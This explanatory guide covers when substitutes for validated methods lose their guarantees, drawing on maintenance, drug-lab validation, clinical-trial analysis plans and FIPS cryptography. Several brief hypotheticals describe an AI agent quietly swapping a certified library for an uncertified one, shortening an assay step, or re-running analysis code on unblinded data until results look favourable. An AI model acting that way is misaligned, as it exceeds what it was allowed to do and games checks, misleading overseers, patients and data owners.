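The crash had other causes besides the crack. The pylon cut hydraulic lines as it tore away, and panels that provided extra lift on the front of the left wing retracted. The loss of the engine's electrical power disabled the stall warning. The pilots followed the airline's procedure for an engine failure, which slowed the plane too much for the damaged wing to keep it up. The NTSB also blamed weaknesses in the plane's design and in the system for supervising maintenance and reporting problems.

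Before the crash, the shortcut's record would have looked reassuring. Mechanics had removed and reinstalled many pylons without damaging them, and one of the three airlines that removed engine and pylon together apparently did so without incident. Continental Airlines had cracked flanges on two planes using a similar procedure, but it blamed mechanics' mistakes, and the key staff at American never heard about the damage. After the crash, investigators found cracks in six more DC-10s, four of American's and two of Continental's.

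### Finding the step that produces the guarantee

A worker considering a substitute should name the guarantee, find the step in the original method that produces it, and check whether the substitute keeps that step. Suppose a recipe for bottled green beans calls for a pressure canner, but the cook has only a large pot and plans to boil the jars for twice as long.

The guarantee has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be false. "The beans will keep well" is too vague, but "no botulism spores will survive in the jar" is specific enough. A pressure canner provides this guarantee by heating the jars to about 116°C, which kills the spores. Another brand of pressure canner that reaches the same temperature keeps the guarantee. Boiling the jars in an open pot does not, because the water stays at about 100°C however long it boils, and the spores can survive hours at that temperature.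 The jars will still seal, and most batches will probably harm nobody, but the guarantee is lost.

A substitute can also provide the guarantee in a different way. Pickling the beans prevents botulism through acidity instead of heat, but the cook needs a tested recipe, because the evidence for pressure canning doesn't show how much vinegar to use. In the blood-pressure example, the unstructured model maintains the 5% error rate by estimating from the data how readings at different visits vary together. An analyst could instead use compound symmetry with "robust" standard errors, which measure uncertainty from the scatter in the data rather than relying on the model's assumption. That can restore the error rate in a large trial with complete data, but it often fails in a small one, and it doesn't correct an estimate biased by missed visits.

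The step can be hard to find because instructions rarely explain which parts matter. For an algorithm, the best place to look is usually the proof or the list of conditions under which it holds. For physical work, it may be a manufacturer's warning or a test report. The worker can also imagine the worst outcome and look for what prevents it in the original method. At American, an engineer who had asked what would happen if the forks sank could have done the lever calculation in a few minutes.

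If he can't find the step, a record of successes is a weak substitute. To be 95% confident that a method fails less than once in 1,000 uses, he would need about 3,000 uses without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An AI agent can easily run a coin-changing program that many times and compare every answer with the optimum. But the figure holds only if someone would notice each failure. American's mechanics could have counted every cracked flange they missed as a success.

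## Following a validated method in drug and clinical laboratories

Drug laboratories validate a method mainly by trying it on samples whose contents they already know, so that they can tell when it gives a wrong result. This is why the supervisor who wanted batch 12 checked quickly could not let the analyst pick any test he liked.

*ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes, covers the tests that companies use to release medicines for sale and check them during storage. It took effect in the EU in June 2024. It allows other approaches if the company can justify them scientifically.

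### What validation establishes

A hypothetical tablet should contain 100 mg of a drug, which the laboratory measures by liquid chromatography. An analyst dissolves the tablet, and a pump pushes the solution through a column, a tube packed with fine particles. Some substances cling to the particles more than others, so the substances leave the column at different times. A detector records a peak for each one, and the area of the drug's peak shows how much of the drug there is.

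Before the study starts, the laboratory writes a protocol that sets out what the method is for, which properties the study will examine and what results would be good enough.

The analyst then checks specificity, meaning that the method measures the drug without interference from anything else in the tablet. To do this, the analyst can add known impurities, or stress the tablets until some of the drug breaks down, and confirm that the drug's peak is still separate from the nearest other peak.

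To find the range over which the method works, the analyst measures at least five concentrations and checks that the peak grows in proportion to the amount. For a test of content, the range typically runs from 80% to 120% of the declared amount, here 80 to 120 mg.

Accuracy is how close the results are to the true value. To measure it, the analyst adds a known amount of the drug to a mixture of the tablet's other ingredients and calculates what percentage of it the method finds. The analyst might test three amounts, three times each. Precision is how close repeated results are to each other. If three measurements of a sample containing 100 mg of the drug give 97.1, 97.0 and 97.2 mg, the method is precise but inaccurate. A method may give consistent results for one analyst but not another, so the laboratory also studies variation between days, analysts and instruments.

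A method is robust if it still works after small deliberate changes to its settings. Laboratories usually test robustness while developing the method.

A method is validated only for a particular use. A test that identifies a drug normally needs only evidence of specificity. A test that measures traces of an impurity also needs a quantitation limit, the smallest amount it can measure reliably. One common rule sets this limit at the amount that produces a signal ten times the background noise. A validation study for a 100 mg tablet would not normally determine that limit, so the same method may be useless for finding 0.1 mg of something toxic.

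Laboratories also run a system suitability test as part of routine analysis, which is much shorter than the validation and does not repeat it. The analyst might inject a standard mixture and confirm that two peaks separate by the required amount. According to EMA's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023), the test verifies that the equipment and the analyst's operations are fit for purpose during the analysis.

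### Why the evidence does not carry over

After two years in a warehouse, the tablet might contain 92 mg of the drug and 8 mg of a breakdown product. Chromatography separates the two and measures 92 mg of the drug. To save time, an assistant could skip the separation and measure how much ultraviolet light the whole solution absorbs. If the breakdown product absorbs as much light per milligram as the drug, this faster test would give a result of 100 mg. With a required minimum of 95 mg, the tablet would then pass even though it fails when tested by chromatography.

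Both tests give 100 mg on fresh tablets, so the assistant could compare them on hundreds of fresh tablets and find perfect agreement. The validation of the original method also included degraded samples, and the column kept those results correct, so that validation is not evidence that a test without a column is accurate.

Under the Q14 guideline, a change of scientific principle like this one requires full validation of the new procedure. The company should also compare the two procedures on representative samples, show that the new one distinguishes acceptable results from unacceptable ones as well as the old one did, or both.

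If a change leaves the method's principle the same, the company revalidates only the properties that the change affects. For example, a new column could spoil the separation, but it wouldn't alter how much of the drug the solvent extracts from the tablet. Even moving an unchanged method to another laboratory calls for some revalidation, a comparison of samples, or a justification for doing neither.

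A company can also get a range of settings approved in advance. Suppose it has shown that the method works with the column anywhere between 25°C and 35°C, and the regulator has approved that range. The company can then move from 30°C to 33°C without notifying the regulator, although it should consider whether it needs further validation tests. To move to 37°C, it must go back to the regulator. Testing a range for one setting doesn't show that the method works when two settings change together, so the guideline also provides for approving combined ranges.

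The company may also propose "established conditions", the parts of a procedure whose changes must be reported to the regulator. If it has done only the minimum development work, it may have to fix a long list of settings, but if it understands its method well, it can ask the regulator to hold it mainly to criteria such as accuracy. This turns much of a prescriptive specification into a performance specification. *The Role of Enhanced Analytical Procedure Development in Facilitating Post-Approval Changes* (2025) contrasts this route with the slower and more burdensome process of applying for each change after approval. The extra studies cost money, so the route makes most sense for a method that the company expects to change. An analyst or AI agent running the test can use whatever freedom the company has obtained but cannot add to it.

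### What US law requires

Under the US regulation 21 CFR 211.165(e), a drug manufacturer must establish and document the accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and reproducibility of its test methods. The rule doesn't prescribe particular methods, but it applies to whichever test the firm ran. A firm that releases a batch based on an unvalidated substitute therefore breaks the rule even if the batch has no defects.

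A related provision, 21 CFR 211.194(a)(2), lets a firm cite a method from an approved drug application or from the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a collection of official drug standards, instead of producing all the evidence itself. The firm must still verify that the method works under its own conditions, and it can no longer rely on the citation if it modifies the method. Under 21 CFR 211.160(a), the firm's quality control unit must approve any change to a test procedure. The supervisor with batch 12 is therefore not the release authority unless she is acting for that unit.

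Clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, may modify a test if they produce supporting evidence. 42 CFR 493.1253 requires less of a laboratory that introduces an FDA-cleared test unchanged. That laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy, precision and reportable range, and check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its patients.

Before a laboratory reports patient results from a cleared test it has modified, it must establish the test's performance itself rather than rely on the manufacturer's figures. It must determine, as far as they apply, the test's accuracy, precision, reportable range, normal values, analytical sensitivity (how small an amount the test can detect) and analytical specificity (including which substances interfere), along with any other property that matters to the test's performance.

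Suppose a manufacturer's instructions for an antibody test call for 30 minutes of incubation, and a busy laboratory cuts this to 15. An AI agent that sets up the instrument could make this change by editing a single number. In this made-up example, a signal of 10 or more counts as positive. A patient with many antibodies gives a signal of 200 after 30 minutes and 120 after 15, so she tests positive either way. A patient with few antibodies gives 12 after 30 minutes but only 7 after 15, so the laboratory would tell her she is negative. The manufacturer's sensitivity figure applies to the 30-minute test. A doctor who needs results sooner can ask the laboratory to validate a shorter version, but can't waive the validation.

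### When a different column is still the same method

Replacing a piece of equipment doesn't always create a new method. USP's general chapter 621, on chromatography, lists adjustments that a laboratory may make to a published procedure without revalidating it. One is a change in the ratio of the column's length to its particle size, which largely determines how well the column can separate substances. The new ratio may be up to 25% below the original or 50% above it.

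In this example, the published procedure uses a 150 mm column with 5 µm particles. The ratio of column length to particle size is 30,000, so the permitted range is 22,500 to 45,000. The analyst has two shorter columns with 3 µm particles and the same diameter and coating as the original.

The table is based on the assumptions that a run on the original column takes 20 minutes, that the analyst uses the chapter's formula to raise the flow rate for the smaller particles, and that the drug and its nearest impurity start with a resolution of 2.4. Resolution measures the gap between two peaks relative to their width. In theory, it changes with the square root of the ratio.

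| Column | Length ÷ particle size | Change | Run time | Expected resolution | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mm, 5 µm | 30,000 | None | 20 minutes | 2.4 | Original column |
| 100 mm, 3 µm | 33,333 | +11% | 8 minutes | 2.5 | Yes |
| 50 mm, 3 µm | 16,667 | −44% | 4 minutes | 1.8 | No |

The 100 mm column is a permitted adjustment, a kind of pre-authorised fallback, so the laboratory doesn't have to revalidate the whole procedure. It still has to pass the system suitability test with the new column and assess any property that the adjustment might affect. If it makes several small adjustments, it also has to consider their combined effect.

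The 50 mm column needs revalidation, even though it might pass the system suitability test. A resolution of 1.8 would meet a requirement of at least 1.5, but the test covers only the peaks chosen for it, and the shorter column may fail to separate another impurity that the original validation covered. Since the scientific principle hasn't changed, the laboratory can concentrate on the properties at risk, starting with specificity. If the procedure is part of an approved drug application, the company also has to find out whether it must notify the regulator or get its agreement first.

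The laboratory can't avoid this by cutting the ratio by 25% twice. That would bring it down to 16,875, almost as low as the 50 mm column's, but the chapter measures adjustments from the published procedure. The chapter also restricts what the particles are made of. Even if the size is right, the chapter doesn't permit a column whose particles carry chains of 8 carbon atoms where the procedure specifies 18.

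These limits apply to the pharmacopoeia's procedures. A company that developed its own procedure should first check its application, because the regulator may have approved narrower ranges or none.

### The Purolea warning letter

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter of 2 April, addresses a drug maker that relied on AI agents to tell it what the rules required. The letter followed an inspection of the firm's homeopathic drug factory in Livonia, Michigan. The firm told inspectors that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's regulations. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

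The inspectors found that the firm had sold its products without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product of the right quality. (Method validation concerns the tests.) The firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent it used never told it. FDA did not accept this as an excuse and cited the firm for failing to review the documents that the AI had generated. It also stated that if the firm resumed production, an authorised human from its quality unit would have to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

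Purolea failed to meet a requirement and failed to review documents, but the letter does not show that anyone at the firm asked an agent to follow one procedure and received another. The agents' part in the first failure is uncertain, because the letter's only evidence for it is the firm's own statement, and FDA does not report what the firm had asked them.

Many of the violations had no stated connection with AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas. The firm released products without testing them for microbes, and relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. FDA also classed two of the firm's products, for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous AI agents are in a well-run laboratory.

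It does show that an agent's failure to mention a requirement is poor evidence that none exists. A firm that asks for a set of procedures may get documents that look complete, and only someone who knows the rules will notice what is missing.

It is unclear how much human review FDA expects. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that the acting head of FDA's drug centre later repeated the demand, specifying an "expert" reviewer. According to the article, FDA has not said whether a firm may review less once it has validated the AI tool as reliable, and until it does, quality staff who could be blamed for a violation have little reason to cut back.

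### Where the EU's Annex 22 stands

The EU is drafting rules on AI in drug manufacturing as Annex 22 to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The annex is not in force and was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission, and scheduled the group's last meeting of the year for 25 and 26 November.

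PIC/S, an international body of medicine inspectorates, also put the draft text out for comment. The draft applies to AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. It advises against using generative AI, including large language models, for critical work. On that wording, a language-model agent could not choose the test that decides whether a batch goes on sale. In less critical work, qualified people would be responsible for checking that the agent's output suited the intended use.

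This restriction may not last. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, which announces a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, reports that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. EMA asked experts what safeguards could make it acceptable, and whether any critical decisions would rule it out even with safeguards and human oversight combined. A laboratory planning to use AI agents therefore can't treat the draft as permission or assume that the ban will stay.

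The draft would also let a company test a model less if a person reviews its output and the company monitors how consistently that person works. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online column, gives a reason for caution. One of his clients used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing deviations, and its quality team approved each rating. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. Deviations there lacked the words the tool relied on, such as "sterile", so it never rated any above medium risk, although some should have been high. Each rating looked reasonable to the person who approved it, and the team noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of ratings by site. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose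 data it wasn't trained on.

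## Following the analysis plan of a clinical trial

The approved test for batch 12 is binding partly because there is evidence that it works. A trial's planned analysis may be no better than several others a statistician could defend. It is binding mainly because the team chose it before anyone knew what result it would produce.

Suppose a blood-pressure drug does nothing, and a statistician's first analysis gives a p-value of 0.07. She goes back through the data and finds a patient who was already taking another blood-pressure medicine when he joined. She removes him, which is reasonable, and the p-value falls to 0.04. If the first analysis had given 0.03, she would have had no reason to look for him. If second looks like this turn 4% of the negative results for useless drugs into positive ones, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to 8.8% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04), even though she ran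 only two analyses and both were sensible.

If she had decided before seeing any results to remove every such patient, the same code would have kept the error rate at 5%. A reader can't tell from the code when she decided, so the evidence has to come from dated documents.

### What the team may change at each stage

In a blinded trial, patients and staff don't know who is taking the drug, so the team can examine the data for a while without seeing whether the drug works. Under ICH's 1998 guideline, the team writes a protocol before the trial begins that contains the principal features of the main analysis and how to handle expected problems. The team may write the analysis plan, which adds technical detail, later, while the trial is still blinded.

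Before breaking the blind, the team reviews the data without the treatment labels. If it finds that 12% of the final readings are missing, or that a clinic recorded a blood pressure of 15, it can improve the plan without knowing which way the change will move the result.

ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (current version June 2026) adds rules for the later stages. In the table, the "sponsor" is the company or institution responsible for the trial, and an "investigator" is a doctor who runs it at one site.

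| Stage | What may change | Who agrees | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the protocol | Anything | Responsible staff, including the trial statistician | The protocol |
| Recruiting patients | Entry criteria or the number of patients, without breaking the blind | The same people | A protocol amendment that covers the effect on the analysis |
| Blind review | Principal features of the analysis | The same people | A protocol amendment |
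| Blind review | Technical details, such as the handling of missing readings | The sponsor | An updated analysis plan |
| Database lock | Nothing in the ordinary way, because the sponsor restricts who can edit the data | The sponsor | Records of the final checks |
| After unblinding | The data or the analysis, in exceptional circumstances only | The investigator, for changes to data | A written justification and the trial report |

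ICH also wants formal records of when the team finalised the plan and when it broke the blind. If an analyst wants a different statistical model, the assistant should find out both dates. If the blind is still in place, the team may be able to amend the plan in the normal way. Once the blind is broken, a new analysis may still be useful, but ICH accepts as confirmatory only analyses envisaged in the protocol or its amendments.

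These rules give less protection when staff can guess which treatment each patient is taking. If the drug slows the pulse, for example, the team may be able to work out who is in which group from the nurses' records. Some trials have no blinding.

### The COMPare project

Doctors usually learn about a trial from a journal article, which may not reveal that the plan changed. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. The journals were *The Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *Annals of Internal Medicine* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines under which authors should report every outcome they specified in advance and explain any later change.

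For each trial, the researchers took the list of outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began. If they couldn't find such a protocol, they used the entry in a public trial register. They then searched the article and its appendices for each outcome, which took between one and seven hours per trial. If the article declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported.

They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The articles left out 386 of the 915 outcomes the trials had specified, including 19 of the 97 primary outcomes, the main ones a trial sets out to measure. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* gives slightly lower totals for the same 67 trials, 354 missing and 357 added, but the later paper's own table supports the higher ones.

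COMPare looked at which outcomes the authors reported. It didn't look at which statistical models they used or try to establish why they made the changes. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite gives more reason to suspect bias. It found eight studies of the effect of switching outcomes, and in half the trials the switch favoured statistically significant results.

A disputed trial in *Annals* shows how a vague plan can allow outcome switching. According to Goldacre (2016), in *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?*, the researchers had specified "glycaemic control" (control of blood sugar) as a primary outcome. HbA1c, a common measure of blood sugar over several months, did not change significantly, and the article reported it as a secondary outcome. Fasting glucose and an index of insulin resistance did change significantly, and the article reported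 both as primary. The editors replied that the researchers had interpreted "glycaemic control" differently from COMPare. That may be true, but readers cannot check whether the researchers chose that interpretation before or after seeing the results.

The *Annals* editors also objected that a specified outcome or method can turn out to be a poor one, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship." Goldacre agreed that teams may change outcomes for good reasons, but insisted that they tell the reader. *NEJM* said it lacked the space to report every outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the undeclared outcomes added to its articles, which averaged about 3 per article, compared with 5.4 across the five journals. It also said that readers could compare the documents themselves, but few doctors will spend hours doing that.

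Some of the trial researchers objected too, and Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed their replies in a companion paper. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of treatments for high blood pressure, pointed out that it had published a detailed analysis plan before it locked and unblinded the data. COMPare replied that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change since the trial began. If the blinding worked, the team's defence is a good answer to the charge that the results influenced its choice of outcomes. It doesn't justify leaving a change out of the article, because readers who don't know about the change can't check when the team made it. The original list of outcomes was also hard to identify, because two versions of the register entry and the protocol, all from 2015, gave different outcomes.

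Another team complained that COMPare counted a measurement at each time point as a separate outcome, which produced 21 added outcomes in that trial alone. COMPare had a reason, since researchers can pick the most favorable month as well as the most favorable test. But counting this way makes the total of 365 hard to interpret, so the share of trials with a discrepancy is a better guide to how common the problem was.

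COMPare sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but *NEJM* and *JAMA* published none. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial. *Annals* later began requiring authors to publish their protocols and any changes to them, as Lewis reported in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols*. But it told journalists that it had planned this before COMPare raised its concerns.

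### The dispute over salmeterol

In 1996, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) began SMART, a safety trial of salmeterol, an inhaled asthma drug. *Misleading Data Analyses in Salmeterol (Serevent) Study*, a critical letter to *The Lancet* by Lurie and Wolfe (2005), describes what followed. The trial was meant to compare salmeterol with a placebo in 60,000 patients over 28 weeks. GSK also asked investigators to report any serious events they learned of in the following six months, though not to look for them.

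In September 2002, the trial's safety board reviewed the first 25,858 patients and found nearly significant increases in asthma deaths and in the primary outcome. It told GSK either to enlarge the trial or to stop it and publish the findings quickly, and GSK stopped it. In August 2003, the FDA added a warning about asthma deaths to the drug's label based on these interim results.

Later that month, GSK sent FDA the final data with an appendix on statistical methods that it had finalised after seeing the interim results. The appendix allowed GSK to include events from the six months after treatment, which Lurie and Wolfe call a significant deviation from the protocol. The table gives the risk on salmeterol divided by the risk on placebo, with 95% intervals. A value of 1 means no difference.

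| Outcome | Planned 28 weeks | 28 weeks plus 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory deaths and life-threatening events (primary) | 1.39 (0.91–2.13) | 1.16 (0.78–1.72) |
| Asthma deaths | 4.33 (1.24–15.21) | 2.50 (0.97–6.44) |
| Asthma deaths and life-threatening events | 1.68 (0.99–2.85) | 1.52 (0.92–2.52) |
| Deaths from any cause | 1.31 (0.83–2.08) | 1.04 (0.70–1.55) |

All four ratios are lower with the extra six months. The increase in asthma deaths is statistically significant over the planned period but not over the longer one, where the confidence interval includes 1. The other three intervals include 1 over both periods.

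Following patients after treatment ends can make a drug's risk look smaller if that risk exists only while they take it. Suppose 12 patients on the drug and 3 in an equally large placebo group die during treatment, a ratio of 4. Everyone then stops treatment, and 4 more die in each group over the next six months. The totals are now 16 and 7, and the ratio falls to 2.3. The longer analysis uses more data, but it estimates the relative risk over both periods combined rather than during treatment alone.

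GSK didn't tell the FDA which period the data covered. The agency assumed it was the planned 28 weeks, learned otherwise only when it asked in April 2004, and made GSK supply the 28-week results. The blog post *Not so smart public citizen charges (2005)* reports that GSK's vice-president Kathy Rickard, replying to the letter, wrote that the company had acted "responsibly and transparently" and with urgency.

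Lurie and Wolfe accuse GSK of manipulating the data, but the dates alone don't prove a motive. GSK had asked for reports of the later events from the start, and it may have thought them relevant. It could have submitted both sets of results and labelled them, so that FDA could judge the longer analysis on its merits. Whatever its motive, GSK submitted only the longer analysis in place of the planned one and didn't tell FDA.

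### When the plan is wrong

A team should sometimes depart from its plan. One trial in *The Lancet* had specified length of hospital stay as an outcome. Its researchers reported survivors' stays and the time to death separately, and later explained to COMPare that a difference in deaths between the groups could have distorted the comparison of hospital stays.

To see why, suppose each group has 100 patients, every survivor stays 20 days, and every patient who dies does so on day 2. If 10 patients die in one group and 40 in the other, the average stays are 18.2 and 12.8 days, so the group with four times as many deaths appears to go home sooner. The researchers therefore had a good reason for the change, but Goldacre and colleagues point out that the article didn't mention it.

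In the made-up trial, the report should give the planned result first, explain why 12.8 days is misleading, and then give the revised result, which is a 20-day stay for survivors in both groups, together with the 10 and 40 deaths. It should also state when the team made the change and whether anyone had already seen the results by treatment group. Readers need both results to judge for themselves, because they may doubt the revision too. The survivors of a more dangerous treatment may have been healthier to begin with. COMPare followed the same principle when it added two outcomes at the end of its own study and identified them as additions.

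ICH's conditions for excluding patients who should never have entered a trial are a useful check on whether the results influenced a change to the analysis. The team must have measured the entry criterion before assigning treatments, be able to detect violations objectively, check every patient equally closely and exclude everyone who violates the criterion. The statistician who removed one patient for taking another medicine would not meet these conditions unless she also checked all the other patients' medicines.

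### AI agents that write the analysis code

A trial team might give an AI agent its analysis plan and ask it to write the code. Several recent tests cover parts of that job, but none of those described below measures how faithfully an agent follows a real trial's plan.

In *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Automated Research Reproducibility (2025)*, agents built on GPT-4o tried to reproduce five studies of Alzheimer's disease. They approximately reproduced most of the findings in three studies, but never used exactly the methods that the original researchers had described. In one case, they fitted a basic regression and left out the adjustments for patients' demographics. The agents didn't always have a detailed description of the methods, so this is weak evidence that they would ignore a plan.

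*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent (2025)* gave its agent precise plans for analysing personal health data and checked the code with 25 test suites. The agent made substantially fewer critical errors than its underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, made on its own. But people had first rewritten each plan as a description of the function to program, which removes much of the difficulty of interpreting a plan written for statisticians. Both studies used older models, and current ones may do better.

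Agents may also go wrong where the plan is incomplete. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, set 30 tasks using European official statistics. In one condition, scores were 23.4 points lower when the instructions did not say how to rank the results or which units to use, so some of the agents' apparent error was a fault in the specification. Necula recommends checking code against a frozen specification.

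Agents also make the timing problem worse. They typically write code by running it, reading the output and trying again. If the data include the real treatment labels, the agent can see how well the drug did each time it runs the code. An agent that keeps looking for mistakes until the result seems plausible is doing what the disappointed statistician did, and it may do so 30 times in an afternoon.

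The sponsor can shuffle the treatment labels while the agent writes and tests the code. Any apparent drug effect in the output is then due to chance, so the agent can't favour the drug by choosing the version of the code that shows the largest effect. Once the code works, the sponsor freezes it and runs it on the real labels.

This works only if the agent can't find the real labels elsewhere. The industry guide *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (ACRO and TransCelerate, 2025) advises care when a statistics department generates the list of treatments itself. An agent that can search the department's folders needs to be kept from opening that list. ICH requires sponsors to keep programming records and to make each output traceable to the program that produced it, with a date and time. A reviewer can use those records to see whether the code changed after unblinding, then check that the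 trial report discloses any resulting departure from the plan.

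## Using certified cryptography and other officially approved calculations

The same encrypted file can be acceptable or unacceptable in a US federal computer system depending on which program produced it, much as the acceptability of analysis code in a clinical trial can depend on when the statistician chose it. Suppose a federal agency hires a developer to encrypt the medical records of people claiming disability benefits. Two free programs encrypt a record into exactly the same bytes, but only one has a government certificate, so the developer must use that one.

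The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the programme that issues the certificates. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* reports more than 1,000 active certificates. Laboratories now test products against Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3, which applies to every US federal agency. Private firms can follow it voluntarily or commit to it in a contract.

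### From an algorithm to a working module

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a calculation. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), for example, uses a secret key to scramble a message, and anyone with the key can unscramble it. AES is on NIST's published lists of approved algorithms, but that approval is no evidence that a particular programmer has coded it correctly.

NIST runs a separate programme that tests the actual code by comparing its output with known answers, according to the agency's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025). This catches mistakes in the arithmetic, but it wouldn't catch a program that leaves the key where other software can read it or makes keys with a predictable random-number generator.

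FIPS 140-3 therefore covers the whole module, the piece of hardware or software that does the cryptography. The standard sets requirements in 11 areas and defines four levels of security. The vendor pays an accredited independent laboratory to test the module, and the two governments review the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate.

The user also has to run the module properly. Each module has a Security Policy that specifies how to set it up. NIST's *Caveats* explains that some certificates apply only if the user has installed and configured the module as this policy specifies. Otherwise, NIST doesn't regard the module as validated. Many modules have both an approved mode and a non-approved mode, which may allow other algorithms. A correctly installed module may still be able to run in non-approved mode, so the developer may have to change further settings.

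Suppose the developer's program uses version 4.2 of a certified library. A new feature won't compile with it, so his AI agent switches to a popular library that has no certificate. Both libraries use AES with the same key length, so the program still meets the requirement for an approved algorithm. The old records still open and every test passes, but the program no longer protects the records with a validated module.

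The table shows this change and some others he might make.

| What the program uses | Approved algorithm? | Tested implementation? | Validated module in approved mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2, set up as its policy specifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A library with no certificates, using AES | Yes | No | No |
| A library whose AES code passed NIST's tests, but with no module certificate | Yes | Yes | No |
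| Version 4.2, using AES without the required setup | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version 4.2 in non-approved mode, using an unapproved algorithm | No | No | No |

Even an upgrade to version 4.3 could lose the validation, because each entry in NIST's public list gives the version that the laboratory tested and, where it matters, the operating environment. Some moves to similar environments are allowed, but the developer has to check the rules before changing servers.

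Product labels can mislead him too. A vendor that believes its product meets the standard may call it "FIPS 140-3 compliant" even though no laboratory has tested it. A product can also contain a validated module without being validated itself, and NIST gives no assurance that such a product uses the module correctly. For instance, a record-keeping system might use the module for saved files but its own code for backups. NIST advises buyers to ask for a signed letter stating that the module provides all the cryptography in the product, and to check the certificate number against the list.

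### Why uncertified encryption counts as none

If an agency specifies that information needs cryptographic protection, the cryptography must be validated. NIST views unvalidated cryptography as "providing no protection to the information or data" and treats the data as unprotected plaintext (ordinary readable text).

Under NIST's position, the agency would have to treat the records as if it had never encrypted them, even though a thief who stole the agency's laptop would probably find uncertified AES as hard to break as certified AES. The developer couldn't defend his substitute by showing that nobody had managed to read the records.

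Requiring a certificate spares government offices from having to judge encryption products themselves. Before the programme began in 1995, each office had to do so without common requirements, according to NIST's manual. An office can't judge a product by looking at its output, because encrypted data usually look random whether the encryption is good or bad.

The disadvantage is that an excellent uncertified library gets no more credit than a hastily invented cipher. The agency still has reason to keep uncertified encryption on while the developer looks for a certified replacement, because it makes the records harder to steal even though it doesn't meet the requirement.

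The rule also has a limited scope. Suppose he uses a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint, to find duplicate photographs. If no security depends on the fingerprints, he can normally choose whichever function is fastest.

### A respected algorithm that is not approved

ChaCha20-Poly1305 is a widely used alternative to AES that encrypts data and detects tampering. It runs quickly on phones that lack AES hardware, and it is one of the options in TLS 1.3, a protocol that secures much of the traffic on the web. Cryptographers have studied it for years without publishing a practical attack on the full algorithm.

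NIST has nevertheless left it off its lists of approved algorithms. A federal agency therefore can't use it where the rules require validated cryptography, although the omission isn't a finding that the algorithm is insecure. NIST revises the lists, so the developer should check the current ones.

He could end up using ChaCha20-Poly1305 without choosing it. When a phone connects to a web server, the two agree on an algorithm that both support. If the agency's server allows both AES and ChaCha20-Poly1305, some phones may use ChaCha20-Poly1305. To prevent this, he has to remove it from the server's settings. Federal agencies must support TLS 1.3 by January 2030, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), but supporting the protocol doesn't mean they may use every algorithm in it.

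### When an approval runs out

A cryptographic module's certificate can become less useful even if the module's code does not change. Under NIST's timetable, agencies could put modules certified under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, into new systems until 21 September 2026. The remaining certificates then moved to a Historical list, and agencies may use those modules only in existing systems.

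An agency that has run a FIPS 140-2 module in its payroll system since 2023 can therefore keep it there, but it shouldn't install the same module in a new system in October 2026. An AI agent that copied the payroll system's cryptographic settings into the new system would be using a module that is acceptable only in existing systems. Allison, who works for a Linux vendor and so has a commercial interest in the subject, warns in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that the change also affects audits of defence contractors.

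A historical certificate is different from a revoked one. NIST revokes a certificate when the validation is no longer valid, and agencies must then stop using the module.

Algorithms can lose their approval too. A powerful enough quantum computer could break several public-key methods, which programs use to agree on secret keys and to sign documents. Help Net Security reports that NIST will deprecate these methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Until then, data owners may keep using a deprecated method after assessing the risk. Some sensitive federal systems must replace their key-agreement methods by the end of 2030 and their signature methods by the end of 2031. A developer building one of these systems to last ten years needs to plan for the replacement now.

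### Waiting for a certificate

The main complaint about validation is that it takes too long. According to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on the tracking site sec-certs, one Intel module was on NIST's list of modules in process for at least 341 days before it reached the final stage in May 2026. It spent 250 of those days waiting for a review to start. The 341 days don't include the laboratory's testing before the module joined the list.

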